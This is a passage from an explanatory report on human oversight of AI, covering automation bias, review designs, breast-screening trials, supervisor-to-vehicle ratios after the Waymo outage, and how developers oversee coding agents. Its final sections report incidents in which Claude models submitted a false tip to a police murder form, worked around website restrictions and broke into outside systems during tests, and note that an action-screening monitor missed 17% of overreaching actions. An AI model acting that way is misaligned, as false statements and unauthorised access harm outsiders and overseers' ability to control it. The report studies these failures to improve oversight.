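Almost all the systems in those experiments predate today's generative AI. The same three researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only experiments with generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts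 of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain that.

The new figures have two weaknesses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The other 91% cannot show whether adding a person makes the AI's decisions better or worse.

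Medical research often has the same gap. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies in which clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. A hospital needs that comparison to decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist should check every output of software the hospital already has. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, is an exception because it also reports how the AI performed alone. The clinicians diagnosed 75% of cases correctly with traditional resources and 82% to 85% with an AI, depending on whether its opinion came first or second. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to tell whether the clinicians had made its answers worse.

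### Would professionals do better in their own jobs?

Most of these experiments differ from real work in ways that could make reviewers look worse than they are. Each Greek teacher marked one exercise by an imaginary pupil, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The people choosing job candidates had four minutes and would never meet the person they picked. Paid online workers gain less from AI than other participants, according to the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much professionals gain.

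People doing a one-off task also have no time to learn how a system tends to behave. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the papers behind the 2024 analysis and argues that such experiments neglect learning and feedback. A caseworker who has used a model for a year may know that it misreads seasonal workers' payslips. The hiring and banking professionals complained that they never found out whether their choices or the AI's had been right.

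Fuller simulations do show professionals benefiting from AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with an AI's help and 62% without it, after statistical adjustment. A large Swedish mammography trial also found benefits in actual screening. But both studies compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't, so they are better evidence for giving doctors AI than for having doctors check its decisions.

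The radiology experiment is the most realistic. Its participants were practising radiologists, most of them working for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and they used an interface like their usual one. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had diagnosed the same patients in hospital. Some had a bonus at stake but did no better than the others. However, the participants had relatively little time to get used to this particular AI, which was an academic system from 2019.

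Real work can also be harder than an experiment. Teachers have no checklist of correct answers, and Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead people either to defer more to the AI or to judge more independently. In some jobs, reviewers can work for years without finding out which of their overrides were mistakes. An employer seldom learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, and a benefits office may never hear from someone it wrongly turned away.

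The objection is therefore a good reason not to copy h and f from an experiment into an impact assessment, but a weaker reason to assume that professionals will pass the break-even test, because few studies of real work have measured how the AI performs alone. The benefits office would have to measure its own reviewers. It could randomly select 1,000 reviewed applications, including those where the caseworker agreed with the model, and have experienced staff investigate each one without seeing the earlier decisions.

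If the model is wrong 2% of the time, that sample would contain only about 20 errors. If caseworkers corrected 12 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The sample would give a much more precise estimate of the false-override rate, because it would contain about 980 correct recommendations. If caseworkers overrode 49 of those, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 7%. The office could then conclude that review was making decisions worse, despite the uncertainty about h, because at any false-override rate above about 2%, review would add more errors than it removed even if caseworkers caught every mistake.

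## What makes human oversight effective, and when should it not be relied on?

If reviewers make an office's decisions worse, the office can redesign the review or stop relying on it. The right choice depends on why the review fails. For example, a team leader who cannot see an applicant's bank statements needs a different remedy from one who is afraid to object.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

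In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective at this if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the outcome. The benefits office's team leader has it if cancelling a selection releases the payment, but not if the payment software processes cancellations only at the end of the month, when the claimant's rent is already overdue. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The team leader lacks this if she sees only a name and a score of 87. Even the full file may not be enough if nobody has told her that the model misreads seasonal workers' payslips.

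Self-control means that she can choose any available action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. After 150 files in an afternoon, she may have the authority and the documents and still click through without paying attention. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk. If the city judges her by how many invalid claims her team finds, every selection she cancels counts against her. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them.

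The four conditions are useful for diagnosing problems, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Training won't help a team leader whose cancellations arrive too late. The conditions are less useful for predicting results, because Sterz and colleagues reached them by argument, without comparing overseers who meet them with overseers who don't. They also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. An office could conclude that all four conditions hold and still find that its caseworkers override too many correct outputs.

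### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A caseworker who sees the model's recommendation before she opens the file tends to notice evidence that fits it. One remedy is for her to decide first. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before deciding partly countered this effect, though people liked the system less. The benefit may be small, since the trial with 70 clinicians found a difference of only about three percentage points between deciding first and seeing the recommendation first.

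Independent judgement also takes a lot of time. If it takes 20 minutes per case and a quick look at the model's recommendation takes five, 10,000 reviews need about 3,300 hours instead of 830, or roughly one and a half extra caseworkers. The office must also decide what happens when the caseworker and the model disagree. If she is less accurate than the model and always keeps her own answer, the office has paid for a model that doesn't change any decisions.

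### Sending only some cases to people

Automating the cases where the system is confident and giving people the rest takes less human work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this approach on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up and earned more for correct answers. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

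In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. Where the AI was undecided, at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they clearly added something. Where the AI put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. The researchers used these limits to design a second experiment, with 2,000 new participants:

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
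|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | About 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

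Dividing the cases gave the best results and cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. The gain over the AI alone was a modest 1.6 percentage points but unlikely to be due to chance. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

The experiment also tested uncertainty displays. People were more accurate when they saw the AI's estimate, and rounding it to three values worked as well as showing an exact figure. With either display, though, they were about a point less accurate than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information, which a clearer display of the AI's confidence would not correct. Of the statements that first-stage participants had marked as certainly false, 29% were true.

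In the benefits office, the model is wrong in 200 of 10,000 recommendations, and reviewing every file raises the number of wrong decisions to 570. Suppose caseworkers instead review only the 1,000 least certain recommendations, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. If they still correct 60% of errors and override 5% of correct outputs, they fix 72 decisions and make 44 correct ones wrong. Reviewing a tenth of the files therefore lowers the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 172.

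This works only if the errors are concentrated among the uncertain cases. The other 9,000 recommendations still contain 80 errors, and nobody reviews those recommendations. Some of the errors may involve unusual families for whom the model assigns high confidence to a wrong recommendation, so the office would need to check a random sample of the 9,000 too. It would also have to make sure the law allows it to decide these cases automatically.

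### Explanations

If the model shows which payslip led to its recommendation, a caseworker can check that payslip. Similarly, a breast-screening AI can draw a box around a suspicious spot for a human reader to check. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second of two human readers with an AI from Google. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. At one centre, the pair also made the final decision when the first reader and the AI both wanted to call the woman back.

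These pairs were good at rejecting false alarms. With their decisions, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled rose from 88.2% to 96.8%, which in real screening would have spared nearly 3,900 women a needless recall. But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, most of whom were diagnosed only later, after symptoms or at the next screening.

For 84 of those women, the researchers knew where the cancer was. In 36 cases the AI had not marked it correctly, so the readers had good reason to reject the warning, even though it was correct. In 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still rejected the warning. Warren and colleagues suggest that further development of the AI and better explanations could lead to earlier detection. In those 24 cases, however, the readers could already see the location on the screen, and they would have needed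 some reason to believe that a spot they considered harmless was cancer.

### Warnings, training and time

Warnings are easy to give but have a poor record. Researchers told hiring and banking professionals that an AI might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals still followed it as readily as they followed a fair one. Training that shows people a system's actual errors is more promising, because they learn what a wrong output looks like. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that it helps, but add that the benefits of training and of confidence scores have been inconsistent across studies. An office would also have to repeat the training whenever the provider changed the model enough to change its errors.

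Both remedies can make people too suspicious of the model, a danger that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call overcorrection in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, each additional percentage point of its correct outputs that caseworkers override adds 98 wrong decisions per 10,000 cases. To offset this, caseworkers would have to raise the share of the model's errors they correct by 49 percentage points.

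Reviewers also need protected time, even when a backlog builds up. Ten minutes for each of 10,000 files a year comes to about 1,670 hours, or one full-time caseworker. Reviewers cannot read the bank statements without that time, but they may not read them even when they have it. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating was undecided, even though they were paid for accuracy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, recommends making the work stimulating and giving overseers autonomy. This is a sensible proposal, but the paper does not report a measured gain in errors caught.

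### Planted errors and records of overrides

An office can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the cases they review. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. In the benefits office, an analyst would add old files with recommendations known to be wrong, and make sure that no decision on them reached an applicant. With 100 such files, the office could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of errors that caseworkers correct. A random sample of real decisions would have to be far larger to give an equally precise estimate.

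Making errors more common should make caseworkers more likely to object to correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so the office has to count false overrides too. The results also apply only to the kind of error the analyst thought of. If the planted files contain wrong sums but the model's real fault is unfairness to single parents, a good score doesn't show that caseworkers would catch that fault.

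Records of overrides take less work to collect, but Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand when they doubt they can justify changing it. The office could avoid this by asking for a short reason on a random sample of all decisions, including those where the caseworker agreed with the model. It should also record how long each file was open, because a caseworker who approves a file with six documents after four seconds has not read them.

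### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for redesigning the whole workflow comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one with AI. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

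In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score but first looked at the images without the software's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then looked at the images with suspicious spots marked. They were instructed to call back the women in the top 1% for risk unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist always made the final decision.

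Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's earlier safety report, that they wanted to use the bias that AI introduces. A radiologist is more willing to call a woman back when the AI score is high and less willing when it is low. Most remedies try to protect people from the AI's influence, but this one tries to use that influence to move radiologists' threshold for calling women back in the right direction.

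Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. Only about 7% of its examinations scored 10, but they contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, so the second radiologist's time went where it was most likely to matter. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report on the full trial, gives the final counts of women and cancers:

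| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, within about two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers with far less work and no more false alarms is impressive. The difference in later cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

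The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found more than two years later, or never. Early detection can help in the first case but leads to unnecessary treatment in the second. In the safety report, screening with AI had already found more in situ cancers (60 against 38), which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would.

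The trial compared radiologists who had AI with pairs of radiologists who did not, and the AI did not decide by itself in any group. The trial therefore does not show that radiologists improve on the AI alone. Gommers correctly told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, but it is not evidence against replacing them either.

Another Swedish trial did include that comparison. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. The confidence intervals overlap, so the radiologist may have added a few detections or none. A radiologist who finds no extra cancers can still spare healthy women a recall.

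Many workplaces could not easily copy the Swedish design. Almost all of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and most of the cancers they missed eventually appear in cancer registries. A benefits office has no such registry of wrongful refusals. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI.

### Does requiring oversight legitimise bad systems?

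*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security about faulty or controversial algorithms, and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

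Suppose the city council is uneasy about the benefits model but approves it only because a caseworker will review every recommendation. If the review adds more errors than it removes, the council has approved the system because of a safeguard that makes it worse. Without the promise of review, councillors might have asked harder questions about the model.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad. The fact-checkers improved on the AI where it was unsure, and the London readers rejected thousands of false alarms. But in both cases researchers designed the division of work and measured the result. An employer can easily neglect both steps when the law only requires it to assign a competent person. The claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to prove, since nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise oversight.

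### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human overseer to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over the system. This can protect the reputation of the technology.

Sterz and colleagues argue that three of the four conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, together make someone morally responsible, so an organisation that withholds them has no good grounds for blaming the overseer. Overseers who lack them may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash. An organisation may therefore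 believe that someone is taking responsibility when nobody feels able to.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of Elish's idea. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

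The safety board said the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and failing to deal with their complacency. Managers could review video of the drivers but rarely did, and the company had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

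In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona and later sold its self-driving division.

Elish's account fits the criminal outcome better than the cause of the crash. The driver could see the road and use the brake, and nobody made her look at a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person a monotonous watching task that people are known to do badly, and had hardly checked how she did it. Only she faced criminal punishment, though the technology was not fully shielded from blame, because the safety board publicly set out the company's failures.

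### Oversight by institutions and on appeal

Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2024 for a related approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". Its rules are based on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, much as democracies limit officials' power without waiting to see which ones abuse it.

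Under Green's proposal, the benefits office would have to run a trial and show the council how many errors its caseworkers corrected and how many correct recommendations they overrode. Councillors can still misread these figures or approve a bad system for political reasons, but they would have evidence about the safeguard, when now they may have only a promise that it works.

If the evidence is poor, removing the caseworkers does not make the model acceptable. The office could change what a high score does, for example by sending a reminder letter while payments continue, so that a wrong selection causes little harm even if nobody notices it. This is the better solution for harms that reviewers cannot catch in time, such as the automatic hold on payments, even if the reviewers are excellent.

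An office that stops routine review still has good reason to keep someone who can hear appeals. An applicant can explain a gap in her payslips or bring a letter that the model never had. Wrong decisions should also be more common among appeals than among all decisions. Suppose 100 refused applicants appeal, and the office was wrong to refuse 30 of them. An official who corrects 60% of those errors removes 18, and could wrongly reverse about a quarter of the 70 correct refusals before adding more errors than that. In routine review of the model that was wrong in 2% of cases, the limit was about 1.2%. Many people also want to be heard by someone who has to give them reasons, whatever the result.

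Green is also sceptical of human review after the fact, and appeals don't help people who lack the time or confidence to complain. The woman who withdrew her application because she dreaded the check will not appeal, and a successful appeal may come after the eviction notice. Appeals can correct individual decisions, but they are a poor way to find out whether the office should be using the model.

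### What the AI Act can demand

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the explicit duty falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many of the causes. A provider might think a paragraph in the manual is enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because the Act requires oversight to be effective. They argue that providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias, and that the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained overseers should also cover the bias. This interpretation is reasonable, but courts have not yet tested it.

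Proving a breach would be difficult. A single wrong decision does not prove automation bias, since a careful person might have made the same mistake. An authority would need to examine many decisions and know the right answers, which can be disputed. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own 80% fairness standard. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including what the overseers were told and whether time stamps suggest inattention.

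They also want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, not only on automation bias. This would be an improvement, because a duty to prevent only excessive trust gives providers a reason to encourage excessive doubt. They suggest the "gold standard" could be testing each oversight arrangement for bias, but they expect lawmakers to consider this too costly for every high-risk system. A basic test need not be expensive. The benefits office could mix 400 old files with known answers into a year's work, including 100 with a wrong recommendation. At ten minutes a file, the caseworkers would need about 67 hours, or two weeks of one person's time.

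## How many vehicles or AI agents can one person supervise?

One person can supervise many driverless cars or AI agents because the others keep working while the supervisor attends to one of them. How many depends on how long each machine can be left alone, how long the supervisor takes to help it, and whether several need help at once.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers at Brigham Young University, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed the standard estimate in the early 2000s. They called the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out:

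fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its supervisor can help nine others in the meantime. The fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is therefore ten.

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars and each needs one minute of help twice an hour. A car runs for 29 minutes between requests, which gives a fan-out of 30, and the fleet keeps about 33 people busy.

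That figure is an average, and requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they came at random, 34 people would be busy almost all the time, so most requests would wait. With 40 people, queueing theory predicts that about four in five requests would get an answer at once and the others would wait about nine seconds on average. A few spare staff are enough, as long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons.

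A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can make many cars ask for help together. The same cause can also make each request take longer:

| Situation | Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | People fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| Ten times as many requests | 20 | 1 | 333 |
| Ten times as many, each taking twice as long | 20 | 2 | 667 |

If requests rose tenfold and the company still had only 40 people, they could answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars would get help once every 25 minutes. Each car would drive for two minutes, wait for 22 and get help for one. At any moment, about 880 cars would be stopped, waiting for an answer.

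Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated vehicles, worked with colleagues on a version of the formula that includes waiting time. Allowing for queues lowers the estimate of how many machines one person can handle, and during a surge a machine may spend most of its time waiting.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit large parts of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

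Waymo's cars drive themselves but can send a question to a remote employee when they are unsure about a situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power outage one Saturday, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and in some cases the slow answers added to the congestion.

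Two months later, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in a letter that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. If each request took one minute, 70 agents could answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car.

Those figures suggest that the total amount of work was not the main problem, which fits Waymo's explanation that the requests were bunched together. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have taken about 117 hours, which 70 people could do in under two hours if the work arrived evenly. The calculation is rough because the number of people on duty that Saturday may have differed, the same people also served other cities, and the 7,000 crossings exclude the cars that got stuck.

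Some requests probably also took much longer than a minute. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some of the stopped taxis blocked one another. An employee who helps one car at a time may be unable to free it until a colleague moves the car in front. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and extra staff can't help a car they can't connect to.

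The delays also affected emergency services. After a hearing held by city supervisors, the county's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered them, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one linked to the outage. Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, so crews struggled to reach the company while its cars were in their way.

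Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This matters for an impact assessment because a car could pass a test at one dark traffic light without the test showing what happens when hundreds of cars request confirmation in the same hour.

No company is likely to pay 333 people to wait for a surge when 40 can handle an ordinary day. A company can instead plan for fewer cars to need help. When the fan-out falls to three, 40 people can look after 120 cars, so the imaginary company would have to park the other 880 somewhere harmless before they stopped in the road. It could also reduce how often the cars request help. Waymo took this second approach when it announced a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark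 junctions more decisively. Fewer requests shorten the queues, but they also give people less opportunity to stop a car from making a mistake.

Cummings told Insurance Journal that regulators need to address how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A rule fixing the number of cars per person would be easy to check, but it would not have caught the problem in the San Francisco outage, because the same ratio works on an ordinary day and fails in a blackout. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait, tested in a simulated city-wide outage, would be more useful.

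A ratio such as Waymo's 43 cars per person measures how many cars an employee can assist on request. A car that misreads the road without registering uncertainty sends no request, and the Uber test car in Tempe never identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Nobody could watch 43 video feeds closely enough to catch a sudden mistake, and people do badly at watching even one for long.

### AI agents and the time it takes to review them

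An AI agent carries out a long chain of actions on a computer, such as opening files, running programs and filling in web forms, to reach a goal set by a person. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its user then needs 15 minutes to review the result, the user can keep three such agents busy, which is a fan-out of three. If a better agent works for five hours but produces ten times as much to review, the fan-out is still three. To keep 20 of the original agents busy, the user would have to cut each review to about a minute and a half.

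Developers already take shortcuts of this kind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write code. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing its output.

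The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did usually skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the developers had split the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. Some noticed trouble only indirectly, for example when an agent was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-task was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

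The developers most often oversaw agents by reviewing their work afterwards, and they sped this up in several ways. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They ran tests and took a pass as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries of the changes. When they didn't know a subject, they often trusted the agent, and one shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, although two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

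Some developers relied on shortcuts, but one read and approved every line because colleagues would ask how the code worked before connecting their own systems to it. Others let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. It is sensible to adjust scrutiny to the possible harm, but careful review is slow. The developers had not written the code and had to reread it each time the agent tried to fix something, so three rounds of review take three times the interaction time of one.

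Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews also cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Agents have taken on much longer tasks since mid-2025, so skimming now covers a smaller share of their work.

### Why approving every step becomes routine

Many agents can ask the user for permission before each action, which in theory is the strictest form of oversight. However, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent Claude Code approve 93% of these requests.

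Repeated permission requests encourage people to stop reading them, although a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in an afternoon and each request takes 30 seconds to understand. Reading them all would take an hour and 40 minutes, and if one action in 500 is harmful, the user would find nothing harmful on most afternoons. With each harmless request, the user learns that clicking "yes" works. A step can also look harmless on its own but be part of a harmful sequence, as when an agent copies a customer list and later uploads a folder that contains it.

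People who use Claude Code a lot tend to stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

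Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users move from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, and a better use of attention than clicking "approve" 200 times. However, experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and nobody knows how many of the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt should have been interrupted. The data also come from programmers, who can usually undo a bad change, while an office worker whose agent sends letters to benefit claimants cannot take a letter back.

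### Reviewing results or exceptions

A person who reviews only the finished result makes one decision instead of 200 and can test whether the whole thing works. But the agent may already have done damage that the review can't undo, such as deleting a file while writing a report. The reviewer may also see a correct answer and miss that the agent got it improperly.

In review by exception, software screens each action and sends only suspicious ones to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a screen for the company's own tests. If a model tries to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts someone. People can then supervise far more agents than they could watch, and the software can block a harmful action without waiting for them.

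The drawback is that people never see what the screen misses. When Anthropic tested the screen that can replace permission requests in Claude Code, it failed to stop 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. That may still be better than a tired person clicking through requests, but a lack of alerts doesn't show that every action was safe. Exceptions can also arrive together, like the requests in San Francisco. If a website changes, a thousand copies of one model are likely to have trouble with it on the same morning, and their alerts will form a queue for whoever handles them.

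### Having logs and reading them

Agents usually leave a complete record of their actions, called a log or transcript, but a record alone is not oversight. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

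According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the police searched their own records and found the tip only after Anthropic's call. Two organisations had held a record of the false tip all summer without noticing it.

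The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In most of the others, Claude worked around a restriction on a real website when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which in Philadelphia was partly due to a spam filter.

People cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts. After incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which turned out in August to contain another incident, dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Reading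 even those at one minute each would have occupied more than 90 people for a year. The wider search found the known incidents again and no others as severe.

Without the logs, nobody could have reconstructed what had happened. But people usually search logs only when they have a reason to. Members of the US Congress noted in a letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Searches also find mainly what people design them to find, so a search for break-ins could easily miss a polite message on a public form.

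An organisation that keeps logs should therefore decide who or what will read them, how soon, and what counts as a problem. Reading a random sample helps with faults that recur, but a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including a single false tip. Preventing rare actions that affect outsiders is safer than relying on logs to catch them. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects police websites without anyone having to read a log in time, but it also makes the test conditions less like those in which customers will use the agents.

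## How is a system's performance measured once it is in use?

The benefits office has to measure how its model performs in use to find out whether its impact assessment was right. The logs record what the model recommended but not whether the recommendation was right, so staff have to work out the right answer for at least some applications, which takes time.

### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST, the US standards agency, published an overview of this work in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4. For that overview, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with specialists from government, companies and universities. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring:

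| Kind | Question | What the benefits office might measure |
|---|---|---|
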